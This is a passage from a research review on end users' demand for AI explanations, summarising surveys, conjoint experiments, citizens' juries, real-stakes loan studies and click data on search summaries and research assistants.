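For the 2024 paper, the group followed the interviews with an online survey of 31 people who had experience developing models. Participants imagined they were developers, once at a company with a bird identification app and once at a bank whose model recommends whether to approve loans. In each case, they saw a mistake the model had made and a mock-up of a debugging tool. They adjusted the tool until it showed the information about training data that they found most useful for understanding the mistake.

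Participants chose three settings in the tool. The first was the change to the training data used to judge an example's relevance: removing the example, changing its label, or giving it ten times its normal weight. The second was the measure of that change's effect: the loss, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, or the probability it gave to the answer it had chosen. The third was the number of examples to see, from one to ten.

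For example, if the app mistook a sparrow for a wren, a participant who suspected wrong labels could ask which ten photos, if relabeled, would most change that prediction. The answers came from real models that the researchers had retrained on altered data, which was practical because the models were small. The bird model learned ten kinds of bird from 300 photos and was right 57% of the time, so there were many mistakes to study.

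| Setting | Option | Share of 61 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the examples | More weight | 39% |
| | Removal | 38% |
| | New label | 23% |
| Measure of the effect | Loss | 48% |
| | Probability of the correct answer | 26% |
| | Probability of the model's answer | 26% |
| Number of examples | Ten | 64% |
| | Two to nine | 36% |
| | One | 0% |

The survey found no statistically significant preference for any change or measure. Participants' written comments suggest this was because their choices depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Those who suspected wrong labels wanted to correct them, while those who thought the photos were too similar wanted to add different ones.

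In the bird task, however, participants may have preferred loss. Of the 30 choices in that task, 18 were for loss, nine for the probability of the correct answer and three for the probability of the model's answer. If participants had been equally likely to choose each measure, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand, according to a chi-squared test. Some participants explained that loss takes all the possible species into account, and that probabilities are easier to understand when only two answers are possible, as with a loan.

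The preference for ten examples was significant in both tasks. Participants said a group gave them a better overview of the mistake, though some wanted it small enough to keep the analysis manageable. Nobody chose to see a single example, which is the standard leave-one-out form of training data attribution.

Ten was also the largest option, so the survey results don't establish whether participants would have preferred 20 or 50. The tool displayed how much each setting would change the model's performance, and some participants tried all the options and submitted the one with the largest improvement. Altering ten photos will usually change a model more than altering one, so some participants may have chosen ten for its effect on the model rather than because they wanted to look at ten photos.

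These preferences do not apply to end users. Everyone in the survey knew that the model had made a mistake and was looking for the cause. The birdwatcher with "House Wren" on her screen still needs to find out whether the app is wrong. She also has no use for relabelling or reweighting.

Doctors would also have to spend more time reading examples than developers do. A developer can study ten examples once and fix a fault that affects thousands of later predictions. A doctor who reads 30 scans a day would have to look at 300 training cases a day to see ten for each prediction. The larger groups of examples that developers preferred are therefore less suitable for the doctor, who had no time for even a short explanation.

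### Descriptions of a whole training set

End users can also learn about training data without looking at individual examples. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, showed people a description of a system's whole training dataset. They adapted datasheets, which are written for people who build models, into questions and answers for the public. These covered how the data was collected and labelled, which groups of people it included, what uses it suited and what problems it had.

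Anik and Bunt interviewed 17 people, mostly from outside machine learning, and all of them liked the idea of using training data to explain AI systems. More than half had not known that AI systems can be unfair, and one had assumed that a computer would be fair because computers are accurate. Participants cared little about who had created the data, who had paid for it or who maintained it, and Anik and Bunt dropped those questions.

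They then showed 27 people descriptions of the training data for four imaginary systems. The descriptions for a system that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises facial expressions contained warning signs, such as small samples, known problems and large gender or race imbalances. The descriptions for a university admissions system and one that identifies speakers by voice showed fairly balanced data.

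Participants rated the systems with balanced data as more trustworthy (a median of 31 against 26.5, on a scale from 6 to 42) and fairer (22.5 against 17.5, on a scale from 4 to 28). They rated both kinds of description as equally informative, with a median of 6 out of 7. Their knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

The descriptions may not explain the whole gap in trust. The bail and facial expression systems always came with the worrying data, and the admissions and speech systems always came with the balanced data. Some participants may simply have disliked the idea of a computer recommending who goes to jail. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to show some people a bail system with balanced data. No one rated a system without a description either, so it is unclear whether a description of balanced data increases trust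 or only avoids reducing it.

The interviews that followed are better evidence that people used the content. Twenty-two of the 27 participants said their trust depended on what the description contained, and 18 found the demographic breakdown the most influential part. One participant reasoned that an applicant from India should doubt an admissions system if only 1% of its training data came from Indians. A couple of participants said they would have trusted the results more without the descriptions, which had revealed problems they would not otherwise have known about.

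The other five trusted the systems more just because somebody had provided a description. This is worrying because a company could win these users' trust by publishing a description of bad data.

Four of the nine participants with machine learning experience thought the descriptions would be more useful to people like themselves. None of the others shared this view, and everyone except one non-native English speaker found the descriptions easy to understand. Developers who decide what to publish may therefore underestimate how much their readers understand. However, understanding a description was not enough for three of the experts, who said they could not assess fairness without also knowing which factors the system used in its decisions.

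All 27 participants wanted descriptions for systems that make important decisions, and 22 thought them unnecessary for things like advertisements and video recommendations. This fits the low demand for explanations in the diary study of everyday software, which Bunt also co-wrote. But participants were again predicting their own behaviour. They read the descriptions because the researchers asked them to, and Anik and Bunt acknowledge that they collected no behavioural data.

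Ratings of trust are a weak guide to what people would do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that matched a language model's claims about research papers with evidence. They reported less trust in the model than when they used a standard interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. That evidence came from sources, not training data, but someone who rates the bail system lower might likewise keep following its recommendations.

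#### Whole datasets and single examples

The Dutch clinicians' questions suggested that a description of the whole dataset helps people decide whether to use a system, and for whom. If a clinic learned that the training data included hardly any patients over 80, it could avoid using the model for them. Staff would need to read the description only once, before they started using the system, so even the doctor who had no time for explanations might have time for it.

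But the description of the training data is the same for every prediction, so it cannot show the clinic that the model has misread a particular 50-year-old's scan if the data included plenty of people that age. Training examples chosen for each prediction could in principle reveal such an error, though somebody would have to look at them every time. The human resources workers saw no point in knowing about data they could not change, but they might have answered differently if the interviewers had asked whether their chatbot had been trained on anything about German employment law.

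### Later work with end users

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) examined how well people could criticise an AI system, having previously asked how much people trusted one. They gave 39 people information about the training data of an automated hiring system, either as a story or as questions and answers. Both versions contained the same information, according to a project summary, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024). The format affected which problems participants emphasised, how accurate their criticisms were and how useful they found the explanation.

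Accuracy is a better test than trust, because a participant can be wrong about a dataset. However, every participant received an explanation in one of the two formats, so the study can help designers choose between them but cannot show that either is better than no explanation. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, examines how such explanations can go wrong.

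*AIDE* (2024) tries to make single examples more useful by choosing them to suit the user's purpose. It selects influential training examples that support or oppose a prediction, and avoids showing several that are nearly the same. Opposing examples might help the Swiss doctor, who wanted to know why the model had predicted a collapsed lung rather than fluid around the lung. The evaluation included a user study, so people have at least seen examples chosen for their influence and not only their similarity.

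For language models, it is still mostly researchers, not users, who propose how end users could benefit. The *OLMoTrace* paper (2025) suggests that the public could check facts with its tool, which finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in the model's training data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, add that attribution could help people avoid unknowingly plagiarising the texts a model learned from. They say "human-centric" describes the purpose of attribution, not the use of methods from human-computer interaction research.

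Similar examples, such as a document on the same subject, would not be enough to check for plagiarism. Someone who has used a chatbot to polish a report, as two of the four end users did with their English, would need to find the text that a sentence came from. Checking for plagiarism is a stronger reason for tracing training data than any of the four gave in 2023. But Wührl and colleagues note that commercial services do not disclose their training data, so users of those services cannot check it themselves.

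## Surveys and choice tasks: explanations against accuracy and other information

Merlin's users could ask for explanations, confidence scores and more detailed answers all at once, without having to choose between them. Surveys in which people only rate how important explanations are have the same weakness, whereas choice tasks require people to give up one thing to get another.

### How a choice task works

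Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications. System A wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and gives no explanation, while System B wrongly rejects 30% and gives a meaningful explanation. Applicants who rate accuracy and explanations separately can call both extremely important, but if they must pick a system, they have to decide whether an explanation is worth raising a qualified applicant's chance of rejection from 10% to 30%.

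In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) gave 1,919 American job seekers eight choices of this kind. The systems also differed in whether a human took part in the decision, whether applicants could request a human evaluation from the start or appeal a rejection, and whether an independent audit checked for bias. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers set every feature at random so they can estimate how much each one changes the probability that people choose a system.

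An explanation raised that probability by 12.8 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, human involvement by 27.2 and a right of appeal by 15.6. If each point of wrongful rejections mattered equally, an explanation would have the same effect as cutting them by about nine points, although Wang and colleagues caution against reading such effects as exchange rates. Applicants did not value explanations more when the system made more errors, though they might have if they wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes.

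The end user of a hiring system is the recruiter, while the job seeker can only accept or contest the result. Most of the large surveys on this subject likewise ask people to imagine a system diagnosing, ranking or judging them, so they are better evidence of what people think they are owed when AI affects them than of what would help them use a tool.

### Accuracy against explainability

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. In the first, 170 Americans read descriptions of 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5. Reviewing parole cases was rated 5, and organising pictures was rated 2. In follow-up studies with representative samples,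 the average rating was 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK.

People rated explanations as more important when the stakes were higher and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. The system's accuracy made little difference. The average rating was at least 3.72 across systems that were right between 60% and 90% of the time.

Nussberger and colleagues then replaced the rating with a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer leaned towards accuracy, both among 112 people recruited online and in a representative American sample of 1,344. It leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had raised the ratings for explanations. These results are compatible because people want both more accuracy and more explanation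 when a decision matters more, and only the slider required a trade-off between them.

In both studies, the average answer favoured accuracy by only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a good many answers probably favoured explainability. This is surprising, because a completely inaccurate system would be useless however well it explained itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions, which described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, may have pushed people towards it.

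Whether people choose accuracy or explanations depends on what the AI decides. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing expert evidence and discussing it. They voted on which of three systems to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and dealing with offenders.

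| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, jurors cared most about saving lives and not wasting organs. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they worried about subjective and biased data, and some doubted that AI could judge a person's potential to reoffend at all.

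The jurors' choices also differed from their ratings. Thirteen of the 36 jurors rated an explanation as at least fairly important in the kidney scenario, yet 33 chose the system that gave none.

The contrast between health care and other fields may be partly due to the choice of witnesses. A kidney patient waiting for a donor spoke about the transplant scenario, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. The recruitment result also came mostly from Coventry, where 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle option. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three options.

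### Health surveys that favour explanations

Other surveys appear to show the opposite for health care. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danes to choose repeatedly among AI systems for diagnosis and treatment. A physician remaining responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, explanation for 27.3% and performance for 6.6%. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave an adapted version of the survey to 596 people in Singapore. Explainability accounted for 27.7% of the weight there, and the quality of the AI's suggestions for about 9%.

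These weights depend on which options researchers include, because a feature's weight reflects the gap between its best and worst versions. In the Danish survey, explanations ranged from none to as good as a physician's. Performance ranged only from as good as a physician's to significantly better, because Ploug and colleagues assumed that hospitals would not adopt anything worse.

A survey with a wider range of performance shows how much the range affects the results. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed. They did not test explanations, but they did include an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that outperformed a specialist than to choose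 that one. More than half of this gain, 19.1 points, came from matching a general practitioner. If the scale had started at that level, the gain from better performance would have been 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present.

The choice of options doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the Danes and the British jurors. Ploug and colleagues estimated a score for each version of a feature, and adding the scores shows how the average respondent would compare two systems that were otherwise the same.

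| System | Performance | Explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a physician, equally explainable | −0.319 | +1.106 | +0.787 |
| As good as a physician, less explainable | −0.319 | −0.270 | −0.589 |
| Significantly better than a physician, no explanation | +0.267 | −0.836 | −0.569 |

The bottom two systems are almost tied. Jurors faced a similar choice between an AI that was as accurate as experts and gave a partial explanation, and one that was more accurate than experts but gave none. In the stroke scenario, they preferred the more accurate system by 31 votes to five. Five days of evidence may have made the value of accuracy more vivid to the jurors than an online questionnaire made it to the Danes. The two studies also described explanations differently. The Danes compared the AI's explanation with a doctor's, and may have imagined losing the conversation with their doctor.

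Wording can also affect which system people choose. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023. One question offered either an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path, or one with "a higher accuracy" but no comprehensible path. Of those who answered, 70.2% chose the explainable system. Respondents were told that this system was very accurate, but not how much accuracy they would lose by choosing it. By contrast, the juries described their fully explainable system as less accurate than human experts, and almost nobody chose it for health care.

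The surveys therefore suggest that many people would give up some further accuracy for an explanation once an AI seems good enough. If getting an explanation means a decision worse than a human expert's, they mostly refuse the trade in medicine, though not always in other fields. A dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, summarised in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, falls between these positions, with explainability weighted at 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy at 20.6%.

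#### Information about training data

The rash survey also tested information about training data, which Anik and Bunt's participants had found influential. People were 11.9 points more likely to choose the AI when told that its developers had trained it on data representative of the US population than when told nothing about the data. Telling them that the data was disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people made no significant difference. People may assume that training data is biased when nobody describes it. If so, a company would gain by disclosing that its data is representative and lose little by disclosing that it is biased.

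### Chatbots

Research on chatbots has mostly measured which answers people like, and offers only indirect evidence on whether they would accept less accuracy in exchange for an explanation. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Users valued accuracy, as scored by another language model, more than any other quality measured, but they differed widely in how much they valued it.

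The analysis did not measure explanation. Its closest measure was whether an answer contained a link, which might lead to a source. Links accounted for 42% of the gain that Fradkin and colleagues predicted from tailoring one model's answers to each user's tastes. Some users evidently care about links, though a link to a shop would have counted the same as a link to evidence.

People also rate a chatbot's statements as more accurate when it shows its evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments in which people read a chatbot's statements about a dataset with citations, with code or with neither. Average ratings of the statements' accuracy were 2.55 with citations, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. People found the evidence reassuring, but the experiments did not test whether they would accept a worse chatbot to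 get it.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined how well people's stated priorities match the answers they score highly. The study used existing data on 1,396 people who rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored 29,347 chatbot answers. Five qualities averaged at least 76 out of 100 for importance, and 33 people gave all seven the same rating.

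People who gave a quality priority favoured models that other users considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality. Features that the survey did not ask about, including length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the scores people gave. Explanation was not among the seven qualities, but the same could happen with it. Someone who says they want explanations may reward answers that seem well explained but could just be longer.

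More specific requests were better evidence of what people wanted. People who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores. Asking to see the source of a particular figure is probably better evidence than agreeing that chatbots should explain themselves.

### Surprise and disappointment

The same person may want an explanation on one occasion and ignore it on another, partly because of what they expected from the system. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment, led by Yuan Sun of the University of Florida and published in 2026, with 227 single Americans on an invented dating site called smartmatch.com. After answering questions about themselves, participants learned that the site normally produced five "Top Picks". Some then saw five, while others saw two or ten, with a message that this was unusual. Participants could request more information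 about the results before rating their trust in the system.

Participants who got the five matches they expected trusted the site without an explanation. Those who got ten trusted it more if it gave a simple reason, and those who got two needed a more detailed one. Participants were curious even about the unusually good result, which the researchers had expected them to accept at face value. Sun suggests people who get too few matches may think something is wrong with them.

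The experiment supports offering explanations when something unexpected happens, as the interviews for *XAIR* also suggested. It does not show that the explanations made people's trust more accurate. The researchers had decided how many picks each person would see, so an explanation based on matching could not have been the true reason for the number, yet people trusted the site more. A company could use the same method to keep people's trust after a poor result.

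The kind of explanation people want may change along with how much they want one. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021, *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*) summarise an experiment by Riveiro and Thill in which an AI sorted texts into categories. An explanation of why the system gave its output was suitable when the output matched people's expectations. When the output was unexpected, neither that explanation nor a counterfactual one seemed right. An unexpected output may make people wonder whether the system works at all, and a list of the words that influenced the output does not tell them.

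After an error, people want some account of what went wrong. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants compared chatbot apologies and most preferred one that explained the error when the chatbot had made something up or got a fact wrong. When it had shown bias, they preferred an empathic apology. A standard apology came last in every case.

### Preferred formats

Researchers often recommend counterfactual explanations ("your application would have succeeded if...") because they can tell people what to change. Ramon and colleagues tested this recommendation in two conjoint studies, one on online advertisements and the other on loans. People generally preferred a list of the factors behind a decision. Counterfactuals became more acceptable after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan, when it is most useful to know what would have changed the decision.

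The same studies varied the amount of detail. People tolerated explanations with six factors as well as those with three. They preferred specific facts for loans and broader categories for advertisements, such as an interest in sport instead of the names of websites they had visited. People who scored higher on a test of deliberate thinking preferred specific facts more strongly.

Later work also found that preferences depend on the case. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations of a software agent's behaviour with shorter, contrastive ones that explained why it did one thing rather than another. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. Overall, they did not rate the contrastive explanations as higher in quality.

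People sometimes prefer a longer explanation if it supplies a missing reason. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, studied explanations of what could change without altering the decision. In their example, a bank tells a man who has borrowed $20,000 that it would have approved even $65,000. Their improved version adds that his credit score makes this possible, and people preferred it to the version without the reason.

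In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) asked 60 people how a system that summarises patients' reviews of doctors should present its explanations. Forty-five per cent wanted text combined with visuals or keywords, 27% text alone, 20% highlighted keywords and 8% graphs alone. Almost all participants had university degrees, and 70% reported at least intermediate knowledge of AI, so people with less education might choose differently.

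### Stated preferences as evidence

That survey also shows how much asking people about explanations can lead them to say they want them. About 84% of respondents said it was important to understand why the system had classified a review as positive or negative. But when asked an open question about what would encourage them to use the system, eight of the 60 (13%) mentioned explanations or transparency, while 18 mentioned ease of use. When asked what would put them off, 18 named inaccuracy and four named a lack of transparency or explanations that were too technical.

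Most respondents were also judging something they had never tried. Eighty-five per cent of those 60 people had not used a similar tool. In the survey of hospital patients, 72% had little or no knowledge of AI, including 13.4% who had never heard of it. The job seekers chose "meaningful explanation" without seeing one. People probably imagine such an explanation as short, clear and true. Merlin's users became more critical once they saw mock-ups.

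The choices in these studies were hypothetical, with no job, kidney or loan at stake. Ploug and colleagues defend this approach because a general policy should reflect what people want when they are not in distress. That is reasonable for deciding whether hospitals should have to provide explanations, but hypothetical choices are less useful for predicting whether a patient will read one. The next section covers behaviour, including what people will pay for explanations in loan decisions with real stakes.

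Even an accurate record of what people like would not show what helps them. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants used several styles of AI advice to evaluate information. The style they liked most, which they found concise and easy to use, did not significantly improve their accuracy, while a style that helped them more ranked third in preference. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out an AI agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. Most of their ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how often they identified the goal correctly.

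## Whether people open and read explanations

Survey respondents can ask for explanations without having to read one. To use one, a person has to notice it, often click to open it, and then spend time reading it. Researchers can observe each of these steps in experiments, but product logs mostly record clicks.

### Real loans and an optional explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied people who could look at an AI's prediction without looking at the reasons for it. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They read about two unemployed borrowers. The AI had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. The profiles included the borrowers' race, gender, employment status and income.

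The $10,000 loans were real. Chan told participants that if their response was randomly selected, their answers alone would determine what the lender did, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question about this. Chan preregistered the design as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), with a planned 2,500 participants. In that design, participants could either follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower or override it and approve both.

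About 80% of participants opened the risk prediction when they had the choice, but only about 45% opened the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper. Under the registered plan, only a quarter of participants could choose whether to open the prediction, so the two percentages may not describe the same people.

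Chan also varied how participants earned their bonus. One group received a fixed $0.50, while the other received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary in Altiorem's online research library. Participants with the repayment bonus were more likely to open the prediction, which could help them earn it, but they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

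To find out why, Chan varied what participants could expect the explanation to contain. Some saw a hint that the AI might have used financial factors, and others a hint that it might have used demographics. In another version, the profiles replaced race and gender with whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The gap between the two bonus groups nearly disappeared in that version, and it also shrank when the explanation was about finances alone. If the repayment bonus had simply made people impatient with reading, they would have avoided these explanations too.

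The explanations did affect decisions. When one showed that race and gender had contributed to a borrower's high risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. A participant who wanted the repayment bonus could avoid having to choose between the bonus and fairness by skipping the explanation, then approve only the low-risk borrower without knowing whether discrimination had affected the rating.

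Chan describes this as willful ignorance, and other participants disapproved of it. When allowed to reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted biased recommendations, they penalized those with the repayment bonus 13.3% of earnings. Penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had mattered.

The experiment gives good evidence that some people avoid explanations because of what they might learn. But the bonus changed avoidance by only nine or ten percentage points, while more than half of participants didn't open the explanation. Most of those participants must have had another reason, unless they wanted to avoid unwelcome knowledge even with no money at stake. A professional loan officer may behave differently, since she answers to a manager, is subject to discrimination law, and has more than a dollar to gain.

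### What people would pay for an explanation

Chan's second experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), removed fairness and tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. Participants predicted whether a past loan applicant had repaid. The AI had labelled the applicant high-risk, and participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

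Participants stated the most they would pay for an explanation. In the standard procedure Chan used, a computer then draws a price at random, and participants buy the explanation at that price if it is no higher than the amount they stated. They have no reason to understate the amount, because it determines only whether they buy, not the price.

The applicant had a two-year gap in employment. The model was trained on data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. After stating a first price, participants learned from a free private note that the applicant had spent the two years in an accredited training programme. They then stated a price again.

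The note should have made the explanation more valuable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the gap and another feature are equally likely to have caused the label, and 70% of people with this label default.

| What the participant has | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Default | 70% |
| Label and explanation | Default, whichever feature it names | 70% |
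| Label and note | No better than a guess | 50% |
| Label, note and explanation | Repaid if the gap drove the label, otherwise default | 70% |

In the third and fourth rows, the assumed chance of default falls to 30% if the label came from a gap that turns out to be harmless. The participant who has the note but not the explanation doesn't know whether to discount the label, so she puts the chance of default at 50%, halfway between 30% and 70%. The explanation would not have changed her prediction before she had the note, but now it raises her chance of being right by 20 points.

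Participants instead lowered the price they would pay by 25.6%. They may have felt the note already told them what they needed to know. Chan guided a separate group through two cases, one where the note matters because the gap was the main feature behind the label, and one where it does not because something else was. The price rose only in that group, by 23.7%.

Everyone first stated a price without the note, so some of the fall could reflect people losing interest by the second time. But the guided participants followed the same order, and their price went up. Although the walk-through explained a real benefit, it may also have suggested to them that the researcher expected a higher price.

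The design can also separate usefulness from curiosity. Some participants would see the explanation only after locking in their prediction, when it could no longer help them earn the bonus, so anything they offered to pay reflected curiosity.

People outside the laboratory often have this kind of private information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient's odd blood result came from a new medicine that is not in the records. An explanation could show the doctor whether the model relied on that result, but Chan's findings suggest that the doctor might not think to ask for one.

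### Time spent on explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats, assuming that participants would read every explanation. They noticed how little time people spent on the explanations and analysed that instead.

The 283 participants each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw a table of grades, family background, tuition payments and debts, and made a first prediction. An AI that was right in 11 of the 15 cases then gave its suggestion, and they made a final prediction. For 211 participants, the suggestion came with an explanation of which data had counted most, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. The other 72 saw no explanation.

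In 44.8% of cases, participants in Spillner and colleagues' study made their final decision in less than five seconds. That time included reading the suggestion and clicking on an answer, so they spent even less time reading the explanation. But the figure may also include people who had no explanation to read, since the median for all final decisions was 5.9 seconds.

In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, which contradicted both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. They all passed an ordinary attention test in the final questionnaire.

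Spillner and colleagues concluded that the instruction they had hidden in an explanation did not measure whether people took the task seriously. In retrospect, they thought they had hidden it too well. It appeared in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to study the explanation. Some people may also have read the instruction and ignored it because it asked them to give an answer they knew was wrong.

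Participants who decided quickly were no less accurate:

| Time taken over the final choice | Correct final choices |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

People probably spent longer on the cases they found hard and got more of those wrong, so the table does not show that reading made them less accurate. It does suggest that the fast participants weren't clicking at random, since they would then have been right only half the time.

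Participants took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. All three formats contained the same information. The extra time suggests that people read at least part of the explanation, even if few read it closely enough to find a stray instruction.

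The formats that took longer were also more persuasive, but not obviously more useful. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, participants switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI who saw the text, the rates were nearly equal, at 76.7% and 73.3%. Across all conditions, accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the last, about what participants would have scored by copying the AI every time.

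### Sources in search summaries

The largest records of everyday behaviour cover clicks on cited sources. Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on many search results pages, with links to its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who let an app track their browsing. About 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in just 1% of visits to pages with one.

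The true figure may be somewhat higher. Pew ran the searches again in April to see what each page contained, and the summaries could have changed by then. It also matched clicks against only the first three sources in each summary, so anyone who expanded the list and opened the fourth would have been recorded as leaving for another site. On a phone, Google may not have shown any sources until the user tapped for more. But even if Pew missed four out of five clicks, people would have opened a source in only one visit in 20.

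People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when Google showed a summary, doing so in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a summary (26% against 16%). Differences in the searches could explain these gaps, because Google shows summaries more often for long queries and for questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, accounted for such features and for differences between people, and the gaps remained. They make no causal claim because the summaries were not randomly assigned.

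In an experiment for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some, the extension removed AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when they could see it, a reduction of 38%. Hiding the summaries did not change how easy people said it was to find information or how they rated the results.

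Clicks on the sources linked in the summaries did not make up for the lost clicks. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put clicks on these sources at about 8% of all clicks. Pew's figures are similar, at roughly one in nine clicks on pages with a summary. A summary therefore reduces visits to the websites where readers could have checked it, and few readers use its source links.

However, a click on a source is an imperfect measure of interest in explanations. People open web pages to get information as well as to verify it, and someone who wanted to know when a shop closes may need only the summary. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also point out that clicks are ambiguous in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, their work on predicting satisfaction with AI summaries. A person who spends a long time on a page after reading a summary may have found the summary inadequate or become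 curious about a related topic.

### Research assistants and reasoning traces

Researchers have more reason than most people to check a source. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, an AI assistant for scientific literature run by the Allen Institute for AI. The queries were made between February and August 2025 by users who had agreed to share them. One of Asta's two tools writes a report with citations in the text. Clicking a citation opens a card with the passages that support the claim, so the user can check it without leaving the page.

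Users' click rate on this evidence rose by 27% between their first query and their fourth. Haddad and colleagues interpret this as people learning with experience that they can verify claims. The increase is relative, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 12.7% or from 40% to 51%. Even so, it suggests that interest in evidence does not always fade once the novelty has worn off.

In Asta's other tool, which lists papers with a short note on why each is relevant, users' clicks through to the papers instead fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues think the list gave users enough context. If so, a falling click rate can mean that people are reading more of what is already on the screen.

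Even these users read selectively. They skipped a report's introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in just over half of reports. About half of the people who used the report tool returned to an earlier report, often hours later, so a record of one visit can miss some of their reading.

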